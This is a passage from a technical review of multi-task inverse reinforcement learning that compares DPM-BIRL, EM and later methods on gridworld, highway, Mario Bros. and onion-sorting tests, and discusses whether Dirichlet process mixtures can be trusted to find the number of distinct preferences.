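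The learner probably starts slowly because it has to identify which demonstrations share a goal before it can combine them. On this grid, one agent's paths may start in different places and pass through different regions, so a shared goal is hard to detect from only a few paths. A continuous population prior should not have this slow start, because it does not need to match demonstrations to each other.

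The baseline in this experiment is also at a disadvantage because it fits every demonstration separately, even when the same agent produced several, so additional demonstrations cannot improve its estimates. An analyst who knew which agent produced each demonstration could pool them by agent. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of recovering missing agent labels, which matters for anonymous data, such as paths recorded by a street camera, but much less for an app that already records which trips belong to which commuter.

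DPM-BIRL's gain also comes almost entirely from repeated demonstrations of the same reward. The claim that demonstrations from one person can help a learner understand another who wants something different comes from the 2011 model, which Choi and Kim did not test.

### Why bad grouping was worse than none

Choi and Kim's second test put three simulated drivers on a three-lane highway. Two preferred to drive fast and avoid collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third drove more slowly and liked to hit other cars. The reward had six weights: one for collisions, three for the lanes and two for the speeds. Each driver contributed three demonstrations of 40 steps. The table gives means and standard errors over ten datasets, and the last column refers to new demonstrations by one of the same drivers.

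| Method | Average EVD | Groups found | EVD, new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fitting | 0.52 ± 0.05 | – | 0.41 ± 0.00 |
| EM, at most 3 groups | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 2.20 ± 0.20 | 4.14 ± 0.88 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 3.10 ± 0.18 | 0.82 ± 0.53 |
| DPM-BIRL, uniform prior | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 3.30 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.04 |
| DPM-BIRL, normal prior | 0.36 ± 0.05 | 3.10 ± 0.10 | 0.30 ± 0.04 |

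With correct grouping, each reward is estimated from 120 recorded steps instead of 40, and DPM-BIRL grouped the demonstrations almost perfectly. Its EVD differs from that of separate fitting by 0.17, which is about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference if the two errors are independent. Three demonstrations per driver were enough here, probably because the driving styles differ so clearly. The choice between a uniform and a normal prior on the reward weights made little difference.

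EM did far worse with three groups than with six, even though three was the correct number. Across ten datasets, the table reports that the three-group version found a mean of 2.20 groups, with a standard error of 0.20. Since it could find at most three groups in each dataset, it must have found one group in one dataset, two in six, and three in three. In seven of the ten datasets, then, it merged drivers with different preferences. If a merged group includes the driver who likes collisions, a single reward has to represent both that driver and one who avoids collisions.

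With six groups, EM may have been nearly as good as DPM-BIRL most of the time. An EVD of 0.32 in nine datasets and 6.0 in the tenth would give exactly the mean and standard error in the table. For new demonstrations, nine values of 0.29 and one of about 5.6 would fit the results. Other combinations are possible, but such a large standard error suggests a few serious failures. Only the three-group version was clearly worse than separate fitting.

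These failures occur because EM improves a random initial guess until no small change helps, so it can get stuck with two groups describing one driver while a third covers the other two. Spare groups make this less likely. Another common remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the result that fits best, so the highway figures are not evidence that fixing the number of groups is bad in itself. But they show that sharing can work much worse than learning each task separately, even when the number of groups is correct.

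### Four players of *Mario Bros.*

In the third test, four players of *Mario Bros.* contributed three demonstrations each. An expert collected coins and killed enemies, a coin collector avoided killing, an enemy killer avoided coins, and "speedy Gonzales" avoided both. Choi and Kim do not say whether the players were people or programs. DPM-BIRL sorted the 12 demonstrations into five groups. The last two columns of the table show average results over 20 random levels, played using a policy based on each group's reward.

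| Group | Demonstrations | Reward for killing an enemy | Reward for a coin | Enemies killed | Coins collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expert (3), coin collector (1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.10 | 21.60 |
| 2 | Coin collector (2) | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 21.55 |
| 3 | Enemy killer (2) | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.80 | 7.55 |
| 4 | Enemy killer (1) | 1.00 | −0.42 | 1.90 | 7.85 |
| 5 | Speedy Gonzales (3) | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.55 | 6.75 |

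DPM-BIRL misplaced one of the coin collector's demonstrations and split the enemy killer's demonstrations between groups 3 and 4. Choi and Kim count only the first as an error. Assuming each player had only one style, the best matching of groups to players places 10 of the 12 demonstrations correctly. The split is the less serious error, because groups 3 and 4 have rewards with the same signs.

EM used only three groups, whether the limit was four or eight. By the same count, it placed eight demonstrations correctly, even after 100 restarts to avoid bad starting points. In one version, it grouped two of the enemy killer's demonstrations with one of the coin collector's, although the two players had opposite aims.

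The last two columns of the table are a limited check on the learned rewards. A policy with a reward for coins does collect more of them. But the policy for group 2, which has a penalty for killing enemies, killed nearly as many as the policy for group 4, which has a reward for it. Choi and Kim do not compare these counts with the players' own, and they report no results for separate fitting in this test. The test is mainly evidence that DPM-BIRL can find recognisable playing styles in a game with a huge number of states.

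### Tests that match the model

In both founding papers, the simulated agents fit the assumptions of the method being tested. In the 2011 experiments on random problems, tasks have different but related rewards. In the 2012 gridworld and highway tests, there are only three rewards in all, and several demonstrations come from exactly the same reward. These are reasonable first tests, because a method that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work elsewhere. But they give little evidence about how the methods perform when people form loose clusters, or when someone's goal changes halfway through a demonstration.

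The environments were also favourable. Except in *Mario Bros.*, the learner had a complete model of how actions lead to new states. The gridworld had only 64 states, and the simulated drivers differed much more than most real ones do. With real data, an error in the learner's model of the environment can look like a preference. For example, a learner that underestimates the risk of a jam on the motorway may conclude that cautious commuters love the river. If every commuter's record leads to the same mistake, adding commuters would make the learner more confident in it.

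### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since used DPM-BIRL and EM as baselines. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the eight-by-eight gridworld test and added two larger grids with 1,024 cells each. Their method also groups demonstrations with a Chinese restaurant process, but uses a neural network to represent the rewards. All the groups share part of the network, so demonstrations with different rewards help train the same features.

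Over six random environments of each type, their method had a lower EVD than both baselines, DPM-BIRL and EM, especially on the larger grids. The design of those grids partly explains the advantage there. Their rewards follow rules about combinations of nearby colours, which are hard to express as the weighted sums of simple features that both baselines used. The advantage on the original gridworld, where the rewards really are weighted sums, is better evidence that the grouping or fitting procedure improved.

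Bighashdel and colleagues also compared their method with simplified versions that always used two or five groups, while the true number of rewards ranged from one to six. Having too few or too many groups increased the EVD. This seems to conflict with the highway test, where extra groups helped EM. Demonstrations on this grid were only eight steps long, so dividing them among unnecessary groups may have left too little data for each reward. Highway demonstrations had 40 steps, and avoiding merging groups wrongly may have mattered more there.

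In a simulated onion-sorting task, *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* also reports smaller losses for DPM-BIRL than for EM, and still smaller losses for its own method. Neither paper tests fitting each task separately, so their rankings show which way of sharing worked better but not whether sharing helped. Neither runs the 2011 model either, so none of these experiments directly compares the two approaches central to this subject.

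### Drivers, students and patients

Researchers can't compute an EVD for real people, because their true rewards are unknown, but they can hide part of the data and test how well the learned rewards predict it. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* does this with students who used a computer tutor for probability. It groups 53 demonstrations using EM and a method suited to continuous data, then predicts the students' decisions about how to work on each problem. The grouped model predicted these decisions better than other apprenticeship methods and two deep reinforcement learning policies.

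The dissertation presents this result as an alternative to assuming that all students have the same reward, so it supports grouping students over pooling them but does not show how grouping compares with a separate model for each student. A second method in the dissertation, which lets the reward change within a demonstration, beat its baselines on one dataset of students and three of patients. This suggests that DPM-BIRL's assumption of a single fixed reward per demonstration is too simple for some real decisions.

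The dissertation also describes a classroom trial in which students who used a learned tutoring policy did better on a final test than students without adaptive guidance. That policy was learned using the underlying method without the grouping step, so the trial supports learning from demonstrations in general but doesn't show that sharing across different rewards helps.

Driving is the other natural application. In 2015, Shimosaka and colleagues extended a related nonparametric method to driving on different kinds of road, according to Rajasekaran and colleagues, whose own experiments use a gridworld and simulated robot cars. Katupilla and Lakshminath reimplemented Choi and Kim's model in 2026 and still list driving records as future work.

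*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) infers a separate reward for each human driver. Most drivers placed a high value on avoiding risk from the vehicles in front and behind, but they differed in how much they cared about speed, comfort and interaction with other traffic. A population prior could therefore pull a new driver's weight on risk strongly towards the average while leaving the weight on comfort freer to vary.

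The same study uses 35 trajectories to learn a reward and 15 to test it. This design could supply the comparison missing from the founding papers. Researchers could shorten each driver's training record step by step and predict the same held-out trajectories from that driver's record alone, from everyone's records pooled, and with a population prior. The results would show how short a record has to be before other people's driving improves the prediction, and for which drivers it makes the prediction worse.

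## Can the number of distinct preferences found be trusted?

The number of groups a Dirichlet process mixture finds is usually less reliable than the grouping itself. For example, an analyst may have good reason to believe that two commuters want the same thing, but little reason to believe that there are exactly four kinds of commuter. The number depends on the concentration parameter α, how well the softmax model describes people's mistakes, and how long the sampler runs.

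### The number expected before any data

Under the Chinese restaurant process, a task that arrives when i others already have groups starts a new one with probability α/(α + i). Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of groups among M tasks:

E[number of groups] = Σ α/(α + i), for i from 0 to M − 1

*Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2025) notes that each task starts a new group independently of whether the others did, so the number of groups is a sum of independent yes-or-no variables. For 20 tasks, the expected number of groups is 3.6 with α = 1 and 8.5 with α = 5, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.0. The expected number keeps growing, roughly as α times the logarithm of the number of tasks.

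| α | Expected groups, 20 tasks | Expected groups, 1,000 tasks | Probability of exactly two groups among 20 tasks | Probability that two given tasks share a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 7.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 27.0 | 0.0004 | 0.17 |

An analyst who finds eight groups in 20 demonstrations using α = 5 may have learned very little, because the prior predicted that number. Finding two groups would be much more informative.

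α also controls how large the groups are. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026) therefore considers both the number of groups and the chance that a random member of the population belongs to a group containing more than half of it. This chance is 2^(−α), or 0.50 with α = 1 and 0.03 with α = 5. An α that gives a sensible number of groups may still be a poor choice if the analyst expects most people to want the same thing.

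### Why more tasks may not settle the number

The prior can continue to affect the number of groups found, no matter how much data there is. Miller and Harrison (2013) showed this in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*. They took data from a single normal distribution and fitted a Dirichlet process mixture of normal distributions with the correct variance. As the amount of data grew, the posterior probability of one group went to 0 instead of 1.

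This happens because splitting off a few tasks never becomes improbable enough. Suppose all M tasks share one reward R. Moving one particular task into its own group multiplies the prior probability of the grouping by α/(M − 1). Any of the M tasks could be moved, so these splits together are αM/(M − 1) times as probable as the single group. This ratio approaches α, not zero, as M grows.

The likelihood does not rule them out either. Giving a task with record d its own reward multiplies the likelihood by about m(d)/P(d | R), where m(d) is the average likelihood of d over rewards drawn from the base distribution. The factor is below 1 for some records and above 1 for others. Its average over the records that people with reward R produce is

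Σ_d P(d | R) · m(d)/P(d | R) = Σ_d m(d) = 1

With very many tasks, the odds that exactly one task is split off from the rest, against all tasks sharing a single group, are therefore close to α. This alone keeps the probability of a single group below 1/2 with α = 1 and below 1/6 with α = 5. Splitting off two tasks adds about α/2 to the odds against a single group, splitting off three adds about α/3, and so on. The sum of these terms grows without limit as tasks are added, so the probability of a single group slowly falls to zero.

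Miller and Harrison's *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013) shows that, for many kinds of data from a mixture with t components, the posterior probability of t groups does not converge to 1 if α is fixed. The result covers data with finitely many possible values, provided the model gives each value a positive probability. Demonstrations of a fixed length in a finite environment fit this description, because a softmax policy gives every action a positive probability. The theorem therefore seems to apply directly to DPM-BIRL with a fixed α.

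However, the theorem applies as the number of tasks grows without limit, while IRL datasets often contain a few dozen long records. If every record in a group of 20 is like the earlier example with six reward weights, where only one random reward in 729 fits, the odds of a loner are about 1 in 700 with α = 1. The average factor of 1 comes from rare records, which a small dataset probably does not contain. If an analyst with 20 long records finds too many groups, the theorem is unlikely to explain it.

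Short records cause a different problem. Miller and Harrison point out that data with finitely many values may not determine the number of components at all. With one trip per commuter, we can learn only the population's share of motorway trips. An even mixture of commuters with rewards X and Y produces a share of 0.54, and so does a population in which everyone has the same weak preference for the motorway. We can distinguish these two populations by recording more trips for each commuter, but not by adding commuters.

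### What changes when α has a prior

Miller and Harrison suspected that giving α its own prior would not restore consistency. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, prove that it can. In their examples, the posterior probability of the true number of groups converges to 1 when α has a suitable prior, but not when α is fixed. As more data fit the existing groups, the posterior for α moves towards zero, which makes extra groups less probable.

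The effect grows slowly with the number of tasks, M. For a fixed number of extra groups, each one contributes a factor of about log M to the penalty. Going from 20 tasks to 10,000 only triples log M, from 3.0 to 9.2.

Their general theorem requires conditions that IRL mostly does not meet:

- **The prior on α.** It must behave like a power of α near zero and must not give large values too much weight. A uniform distribution over a bounded interval qualifies, as does a Gamma distribution with a high enough rate. An IRL analyst can easily choose one of these.
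- **The shape of the components.** Each must be the same distribution on the real line, shifted to a different place and equal to zero outside an interval. Demonstrations are sequences of states and actions, so they don't have this form.
- **Complete separation.** No observation may be possible under two components. The softmax policy violates this condition, because any sequence of actions is possible under every reward.
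- **A correct model.** The data must come from the kind of distribution that the model assumes. Few analysts would claim that people's mistakes follow the softmax formula exactly.

The proof therefore does not cover IRL, although the same result may hold there. Ascolani and colleagues say that extending it would require finer bounds on the likelihood than anyone has. *CliPS* (2026), which describes a method for identifying clusters, cites their result as showing that a prior on α ensures consistency. It leaves out the conditions, so an IRL analyst can't rely on its summary.

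The movement towards zero also has the cost already seen with the group of 99: it makes real minorities harder to detect.

A more recent result suggests that the false groups may matter less than their number implies. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) studies data from K true components. With a fixed and sufficiently large α, the number of groups grows with the logarithm of the number of observations, n, but the share of observations outside the K main groups shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. With enough data, the model finds K large groups and some tiny ones, so an analyst who looks at group sizes would get a nearly correct picture.

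The proof again covers only components that are shifted copies of one smooth distribution. It also guarantees little for small datasets, since one over the square root of 20 is still about 0.22.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

Another approach is to put a prior directly on the number of components. A mixture of finite mixtures first draws the number of components, K, for instance from a geometric distribution, then divides the population among them using a Dirichlet distribution. The expected number of groups does not grow without limit, as it does in a Dirichlet process. The posterior converges to the true K if the data can identify the mixture and the components have the right form.

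In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues tested how much this choice matters in practice. They simulated 10,000 points from four normal distributions, one of which had correlated coordinates. The Dirichlet process mixture tended to find a few extra groups, but a good summary of its samples gave four groups in all 50 datasets. When the researchers used a model that did not allow correlated coordinates within a group, both kinds of mixture needed several components to imitate the correlated distribution, and the same summary usually gave seven groups.

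Chaumeny and colleagues found a similar pattern in gene data from 3,005 cells of seven known types. With the more flexible model, the most probable number of groups was 8 for both mixtures. With the restricted model, it was 16 for the mixture of finite mixtures and 18 for the Dirichlet process mixture. Restricting the model therefore changed the number of groups much more than the choice of prior did. They also cite a 2021 proof by Cai, Campbell and Broderick that even a mixture of finite mixtures finds more and more components as the data grow if the assumed form of the components is wrong.

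In IRL, the softmax formula and the reward features determine the form of each group. If the analyst recorded 1,000 trips instead of 100 for each of the two commuters who share reward X but differ in reliability, the factor in favour of separate rewards would rise from about 1,300 to roughly 10^31. No reasonable prior on the number of groups could outweigh a factor that large, so the analyst would have to let c vary between people to keep the two commuters in one group.

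Chaumeny and colleagues think that a wrong model tends to split true groups instead of mixing them, which leaves the results fairly easy to interpret. An analyst could still see that the two commuters are similar by comparing their rewards, but would be wrong to count them as two kinds of preference.

### A reimplementation with mixed results

Katupilla and Lakshminath used their own code to test Choi and Kim's approach, and published the results in July 2026. Their environment is a ten-by-ten grid containing coloured objects, and 16 features describe the colours of the objects nearest to each cell. In the main test, ten demonstrations came from an agent that likes red and dislikes blue, and ten from an agent with the opposite preferences. Each demonstration had 20 steps, and α was 5.

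They measure grouping with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which scores how well two groupings agree on which pairs of demonstrations belong together. An ARI of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the average for random groupings. The table shows results from different parts of the paper, along with a baseline, maximum entropy IRL, that fits one reward to all the demonstrations. The last column is a calculation explained below.

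| Run | Groups found | ARI | Reward error | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sweeps | Not given | 0.800 | 1.182 | 0.30 |
| 300 sweeps | 3 | 0.458 | 1.054 | 0.44 |
| 500 sweeps | 2 | 1.000 | 1.355 | 0.08 |
| One reward for all | 1 | 0.000 | 1.194 | 0.29 |

The run with 500 sweeps grouped the demonstrations perfectly, even though with α = 5 the prior probability of exactly two groups was only 0.0004. When two kinds of behaviour differ clearly, the data can overcome a prior that strongly favours more groups.

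But the run with 300 sweeps used the same α and proposal step size and found three groups, at least one of which mixed the two types. Its ARI was 0.458, whereas the ARI would have been at least 0.73 if every group had contained only one type.

Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the sampler needed more sweeps to leave a poor intermediate grouping. But they also write that the main run reached two groups by about sweep 250, so the two descriptions must refer to different chains of samples. The different random seeds may matter as much as the number of sweeps. One run of each kind is too few to tell how often 500 sweeps are enough.

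The paper's tests of different settings do not resolve this, because they all used one seed and 300 sweeps. Setting α to 1, 3 or 5 gave identical groupings, and setting it to 7 or 10 gave four groups. The paper concludes that these tests show the chosen settings "robustly" recover two groups, but none of the tested settings did.

The number of groups found can depend on how the software divides the work. In a parallel version, each processor updates its own copy of a group's reward, and the program treats copies that have become different as separate groups. With 16 processors, it counted 16 to 18 groups when there were two.

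With three types of agent and 30 demonstrations, the ARI was only 0.58, and raising α did not help. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the agent that liked blue could only avoid red, and its paths resembled those of the third agent, which liked black. On another grid, which had all three colours, the ARI was 0.48.

Katupilla and Lakshminath write that the sampler found the correct number of groups, three, "in all runs," but they also report that on the second grid it found three only between sweeps 150 and 250 and then kept merging two types. Their explanation, that the agents behaved too similarly, is convincing, because different preferences produce different groups only if the environment lets agents act on the difference.

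### Good groups with poor rewards

The reward error in the table is the distance between each true vector of reward weights and the nearest inferred one, after scaling every vector to length 1. For two such vectors u and v at an angle θ,

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos θ

An error of 1.355 therefore implies a cosine of 1 − 1.355²/2, or about 0.08 (an angle of 85 degrees), whereas a perfect match would have a cosine of 1. Two random directions in 16 dimensions would do about as well, since the nearer one would be about 1.3 away on average. The run that grouped the demonstrations perfectly had the largest reward error of the four.

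Katupilla and Lakshminath nevertheless write that the run recovered two correct reward functions, with accurate weights for red and blue and weights near zero for everything else. That description does not fit an error of 1.355. They caution that the single-reward baseline's error measures something slightly different, because it compares one inferred reward with whichever true reward is closer. This makes the comparison with the baseline unreliable but does not affect the error of 1.355.

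This may be partly because the demonstrations contained no information about many of the weights. If the main test used the same grid without blue objects, as the paper's description suggests, no amount of data from it could determine the weight on blue. The sampler also moved slowly, changing each weight by about 0.01 per sweep. At that rate, 500 random steps would typically move an irrelevant weight by only 0.2, while the prior allows values of 1 or more. But a step size of 0.1 did not reduce the error in the shorter runs, so slow movement is not the whole explanation.

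The inferred rewards might still lead to good decisions, because quite different weights can imply the same policy. The paper doesn't report an expected value difference, so we don't know whether they do. But it shows that good grouping isn't evidence that the rewards are right.

### Setting the number by hand

Some researchers prefer to choose the number of groups themselves. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) study animals whose goals change during a recording, and the analyst sets the number of goals. They argue that this lets researchers decide how finely to describe behaviour. One neuroscientist may want only to separate exploring from seeking a reward, while another may want to distinguish several kinds of exploring.

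They also criticise Dirichlet process mixtures for creating redundant states and switching rapidly among them, which makes the results hard to interpret. This objection concerns models that divide a single recording into segments, so it does not apply in the same way to DPM-BIRL, which assigns each whole demonstration to one group.

In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) criticise methods that fix the number of preferences in advance, because analysts often don't know the true number and may choose badly. The analyst may also have to retrain the whole model if people with new preferences appear later. However, they accept that inferring the number with Bayesian methods takes much more computation, especially in continuous environments. They instead group demonstrations by similarity of behaviour before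 inferring any rewards.

The two sides have partly different aims. If the number of preferences is a choice about how much detail to include, as it is for Zhu and colleagues, it may have no true value. It is then reasonable to fix the number, try a few values and explain the choice. But claiming that a population contains three kinds of people requires evidence for that number, which fixing it at three doesn't provide.

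Inferring the number also requires choices. With a Dirichlet process, the analyst chooses α or its prior. The method of Mone and colleagues has settings that control which demonstrations count as neighbours, and it selects those settings by checking how stable the groups are. Even with the correct number, the groups can be poor, as EM's results on the highway showed.

### How to report the groups

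A useful report starts with pairs of tasks instead of the total number of groups. For each pair, the analyst computes the fraction of posterior samples in which the two tasks share a group. This posterior co-membership does not depend on how the sampler labels the groups or on how many there are in a given sample. It can be compared with the prior probability that two tasks share a group, 1/(1 + α). If α is 5 and two commuters share a group in 90% of samples, the data have raised the probability from 0.17 to 0.90. In the *Mario Bros.* test, these fractions would have shown whether the posterior favored the wrong group for the coin collector's misplaced demonstration strongly or only slightly.

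Readers often want a single grouping as well, and the method used to choose it can change the number of groups. Chaumeny and colleagues found this with 10,000 points from four distributions. A summary based on variation of information, which measures how much knowing one grouping reveals about another, gave four groups. Another common summary gave 161 for one of the datasets. *CliPS* first estimates the number of groups, then discards all samples with a different number. This makes the remaining groups easier to compare, but an analyst who uses it should report how many samples it discarded.

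The analyst should then repeat the analysis for several values of α, such as 0.1, 1 and 5, and report the expected number of groups under the prior next to the number found. If the two rise together, the data have not determined the number of groups. The analyst should run the sampler several times for each value, from different random starting points, because one run isn't enough to distinguish the effect of α from that of a stuck sampler.

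Finally, the analyst can check whether the inferred groups predict held-out demonstrations better than one shared reward or a separate reward for each person. Zhu and colleagues use cross-validation, a repeated version of this test, to compare models with one and two goals. If splitting a group does not improve the predictions, the analyst has little practical reason to treat its members differently. But better predictions don't prove that the preferences differ, because splitting people who differ only in reliability would improve predictions too.

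## What has replaced sampling and fixed groups on larger problems?

On larger problems, researchers mostly replace sampling with optimization, which returns one best estimate of each reward instead of a posterior. These methods still share information between tasks, but they keep different parts of the shared prior. Some keep a common mean or a set of groups, while a recent one describes each person as a mix of a few common components.

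### Why sampling becomes too slow

A sampler has to solve a planning problem for every reward it considers. With three groups and α = 1, DPM-BIRL solves about four planning problems per sweep, or about 2,000 in a run of 500 sweeps. The importance sampler for the multitask reward-policy prior has to solve 200,000 for 20 tasks with 10,000 samples each.

This takes almost no time for a commuter with five states. But standard planning methods go through every state repeatedly, and each variable added to the description of a state multiplies the number of states. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes each moment of a simulated drive with 25 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 34 million states.

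Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, move away from Bayesian methods because they consider inference in Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's model intractable even for finite problems of moderate size.

### A pull towards the average reward

Gleave and Habryka build on maximum causal entropy IRL, which models behaviour as

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

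Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)],  V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a))

Here s′ is the next state. V is a smoothed maximum, so a state with several good options is worth slightly more than a state with only one. In the commuter example, this model gives the same probabilities as the earlier softmax policy, because the commuter only has a choice at home. The learner adjusts the reward weights θ until the resulting policy encounters each feature as often as the demonstrations do. Each adjustment requires solving a planning problem, but it always moves θ in a direction that improves the fit, whereas a sampler spends much of its time on proposals it rejects.

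For several tasks, Gleave and Habryka add a penalty. The weights θ_i for task i maximize

log P(d_i | θ_i) − (λ/2) · ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the average of the current estimates for all tasks and λ sets the strength of the pull. The printed objective has a plus sign before the penalty, which would push the tasks apart, but the gradient printed below it has the correct sign.

They describe the penalty as a normal population prior. This is correct when the mean is fixed, and the method then gives the most probable weights under the Gaussian shrinkage model with between-task variance 1/λ.

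However, the analyst has to choose λ, whereas a hierarchical model can estimate from the tasks how much people vary. Choosing λ and the weights together for the best fit does not work, because when every task has the same weights, the prior density rises without limit as λ grows. The best fit therefore always makes everyone identical. A full posterior avoids this by averaging over the possible weights.

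Another problem is that the printed gradient averages over a task's demonstrations instead of adding them up, so a longer record doesn't weaken the pull. In the earlier shrinkage example, a commuter's own estimate had a weight of 0.2 after one day and 0.8 after 16 days. With an averaged likelihood and λ = 1, the weight would stay at 0.2 however many days were recorded. Adding up the demonstrations, or reducing λ as they accumulate, would fix this.

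The method worked well in a nine-by-nine gridworld with dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One agent liked silver, another liked gold and a third liked both, but they agreed about everything else. The learner did not see what each cell contained and had to infer a separate reward for every cell. It had 1,000 trajectories from each of two agents and between one and 100 from the third, whose reward it was trying to learn.

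After two trajectories, the learned policy was nearly optimal in all five runs. Fitting the third agent separately took at least 50 trajectories, even in the best run. Pooling all the agents' data worked for the agent that liked both metals but never achieved a positive total reward for either of the others.

The 2011 experiments lacked this comparison with separate fitting, and the difference is large. But the conditions were favourable. Two very long records already showed what all the agents had in common, so the new trajectories only had to show which metal the agent liked. Gleave and Habryka also chose λ = 0.1 after comparing three values on the same problem. With a λ ten times larger or smaller, results after a few trajectories varied much more between runs, although all three values gave nearly optimal policies by 20 trajectories.

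### Learned starting points for neural networks

The same penalty does not suit a neural network, because a small change in one parameter can greatly change the reward while a large change in another has almost no effect. Gleave and Habryka instead tried to learn a starting point from which the network could quickly adapt to each task. They tested this on a simulated car between two hills, each with a flag at the top. The method failed when the correct flag could be on either side, but so did the single-task method it was built on, even with 100 trajectories.

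Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with starting parameters for a reward network, chosen so that a few gradient steps on some demonstrations of a task lead to a reward that explains other demonstrations of it. In simulated houses, with five demonstrations per new task, the method succeeded in 52% of pick-and-place tasks and 91% of navigation tasks, compared with 42% and 88% when learning from scratch. (The paper's overall success rate of 77% is too high, because these two rates average about 72% with the mix of tasks that its other results imply.) Training one network on all the earlier tasks and then adjusting it to the new one did worse than starting from scratch. Xu and colleagues show that their starting parameters act as the mean of a normal prior if the log-likelihood is quadratic in the parameters,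 but they call this a coarse approximation for deep networks. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, keep more of the Bayesian model. One network turns a demonstration into a distribution over a hidden variable that identifies the task, and another computes the reward from that variable. The method therefore represents uncertainty about the task, but not about the reward for a given value of the variable. It doesn't need task labels or a formula for the environment's dynamics, but it has to run new trials in the environment or a simulator.

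### Finding groups by optimization

Other methods keep the groups of a Dirichlet process mixture but stop sampling the rewards. Bighashdel and colleagues argue that samplers converge too slowly when deep networks represent the rewards, and that the usual alternative, variational inference, requires restrictive assumptions. Their method still samples each demonstration's group but trains the networks by gradient steps.

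This makes it possible to fit networks with many parameters, but it still requires planning. One version solves one planning problem for each group and one for each demonstration's possible new group, so a pass through 20 demonstrations in three groups requires solving at least 23. It also gives each group a single reward, without measuring the uncertainty in that reward.

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* combines grouping and reward learning in one optimization problem. Following Ziebart and colleagues (2008), it argues against the softmax likelihood used in DPM-BIRL. That likelihood multiplies the probabilities of separate choices, so the probability of a route depends on how many choices it involves, which the paper calls label bias.

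Suppose a commuter can take a direct road to the office or a second road that later splits into two lanes, and all three routes are equally good. The softmax policy gives the direct road a probability of 1/2 and each lane 1/4. A maximum entropy model makes the probability of a whole route proportional to exp(total reward), so each route gets 1/3. If people use the three routes equally often, a learner that assumes the softmax policy with c = 1 will infer that the second road is worth 0.69 more than the direct road.

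Whether this is a mistake depends on how people choose. A commuter who compares complete routes may well use each one a third of the time, but one who picks a road first and a lane later should behave as the softmax policy predicts.

The optimization problem is to maximize

Σ_d H(P_d) − H(π)

Here P_d is the distribution of trajectories in group d, π lists the groups' shares of the demonstrations, and H(p) = −Σ p log p is entropy, which is larger when probabilities are more evenly spread. Each P_d must match the average features of the demonstrations in its group. The second term favours a few unequal groups and takes the place of α. Neither α nor the base distribution appears in the final problem, although the paper presents the problem as combining maximum entropy IRL with a Dirichlet process mixture.

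As written, this objective can give the wrong grouping a higher score. Suppose one commuter always takes the motorway and another always takes the river road. If we ignore traffic jams, each trip is one of two possible trajectories. With two separate groups, both trajectory distributions have zero entropy and H(π) is 0.69, so the objective is −0.69. With one merged group, the trajectory entropy is 0.69 and H(π) is zero, so the objective is +0.69. The merged group scores higher because its behaviour is more varied, whereas clustering should group similar behaviour together.

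In the experiments, however, the method found the correct two groups in most runs and merged them in only a few, so its gradient procedure probably does not reach this maximum. The paper omits the derivation of the gradients, so it is hard to tell why the procedure works.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm that removes blemished onions from a conveyor. The researchers had seen workers in a real processing shed use two techniques: picking up and inspecting one onion at a time, which is slow but accurate, and rolling several onions over for a quick look. In the test below, 12 of the 24 onions were blemished.

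| Source of the behaviour | Inspecting: blemished onions removed | Inspecting: good onions removed | Rolling: blemished onions removed | Rolling: good onions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Maximum entropy method | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| DPM-BIRL | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| EM | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The maximum entropy method came closest to the demonstrator, but only by one onion on some counts. The paper reports no error bars for these counts, so they are weak evidence for the label-bias argument. The learned inspecting policy sometimes got stuck picking up and putting down the same onion.

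This method returns one grouping and doesn't measure how close the alternatives were. An analyst therefore can't use it to calculate how often two demonstrations share a group, which is possible with DPM-BIRL's samples.

### Common components instead of groups

Tran and colleagues neither sort people into groups nor pull them towards one average. They assume that everyone's behaviour is a mix of k common components. For person i, the score of action a in state s is

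Θ_i(s,a) = W_i1 · φ_1(s,a) + … + W_ik · φ_k(s,a)

Everyone shares the components φ, and each person i has their own loadings W_i. A softmax turns the scores into action probabilities. One action in each state always has a score of zero, so with two actions the other score is the log-odds of choosing the other action. The table of all scores, with one row per person, has rank at most k, so statisticians call the model low-rank. A division into k groups is the special case in which each person has a loading of 1 on one component and 0 on the rest.

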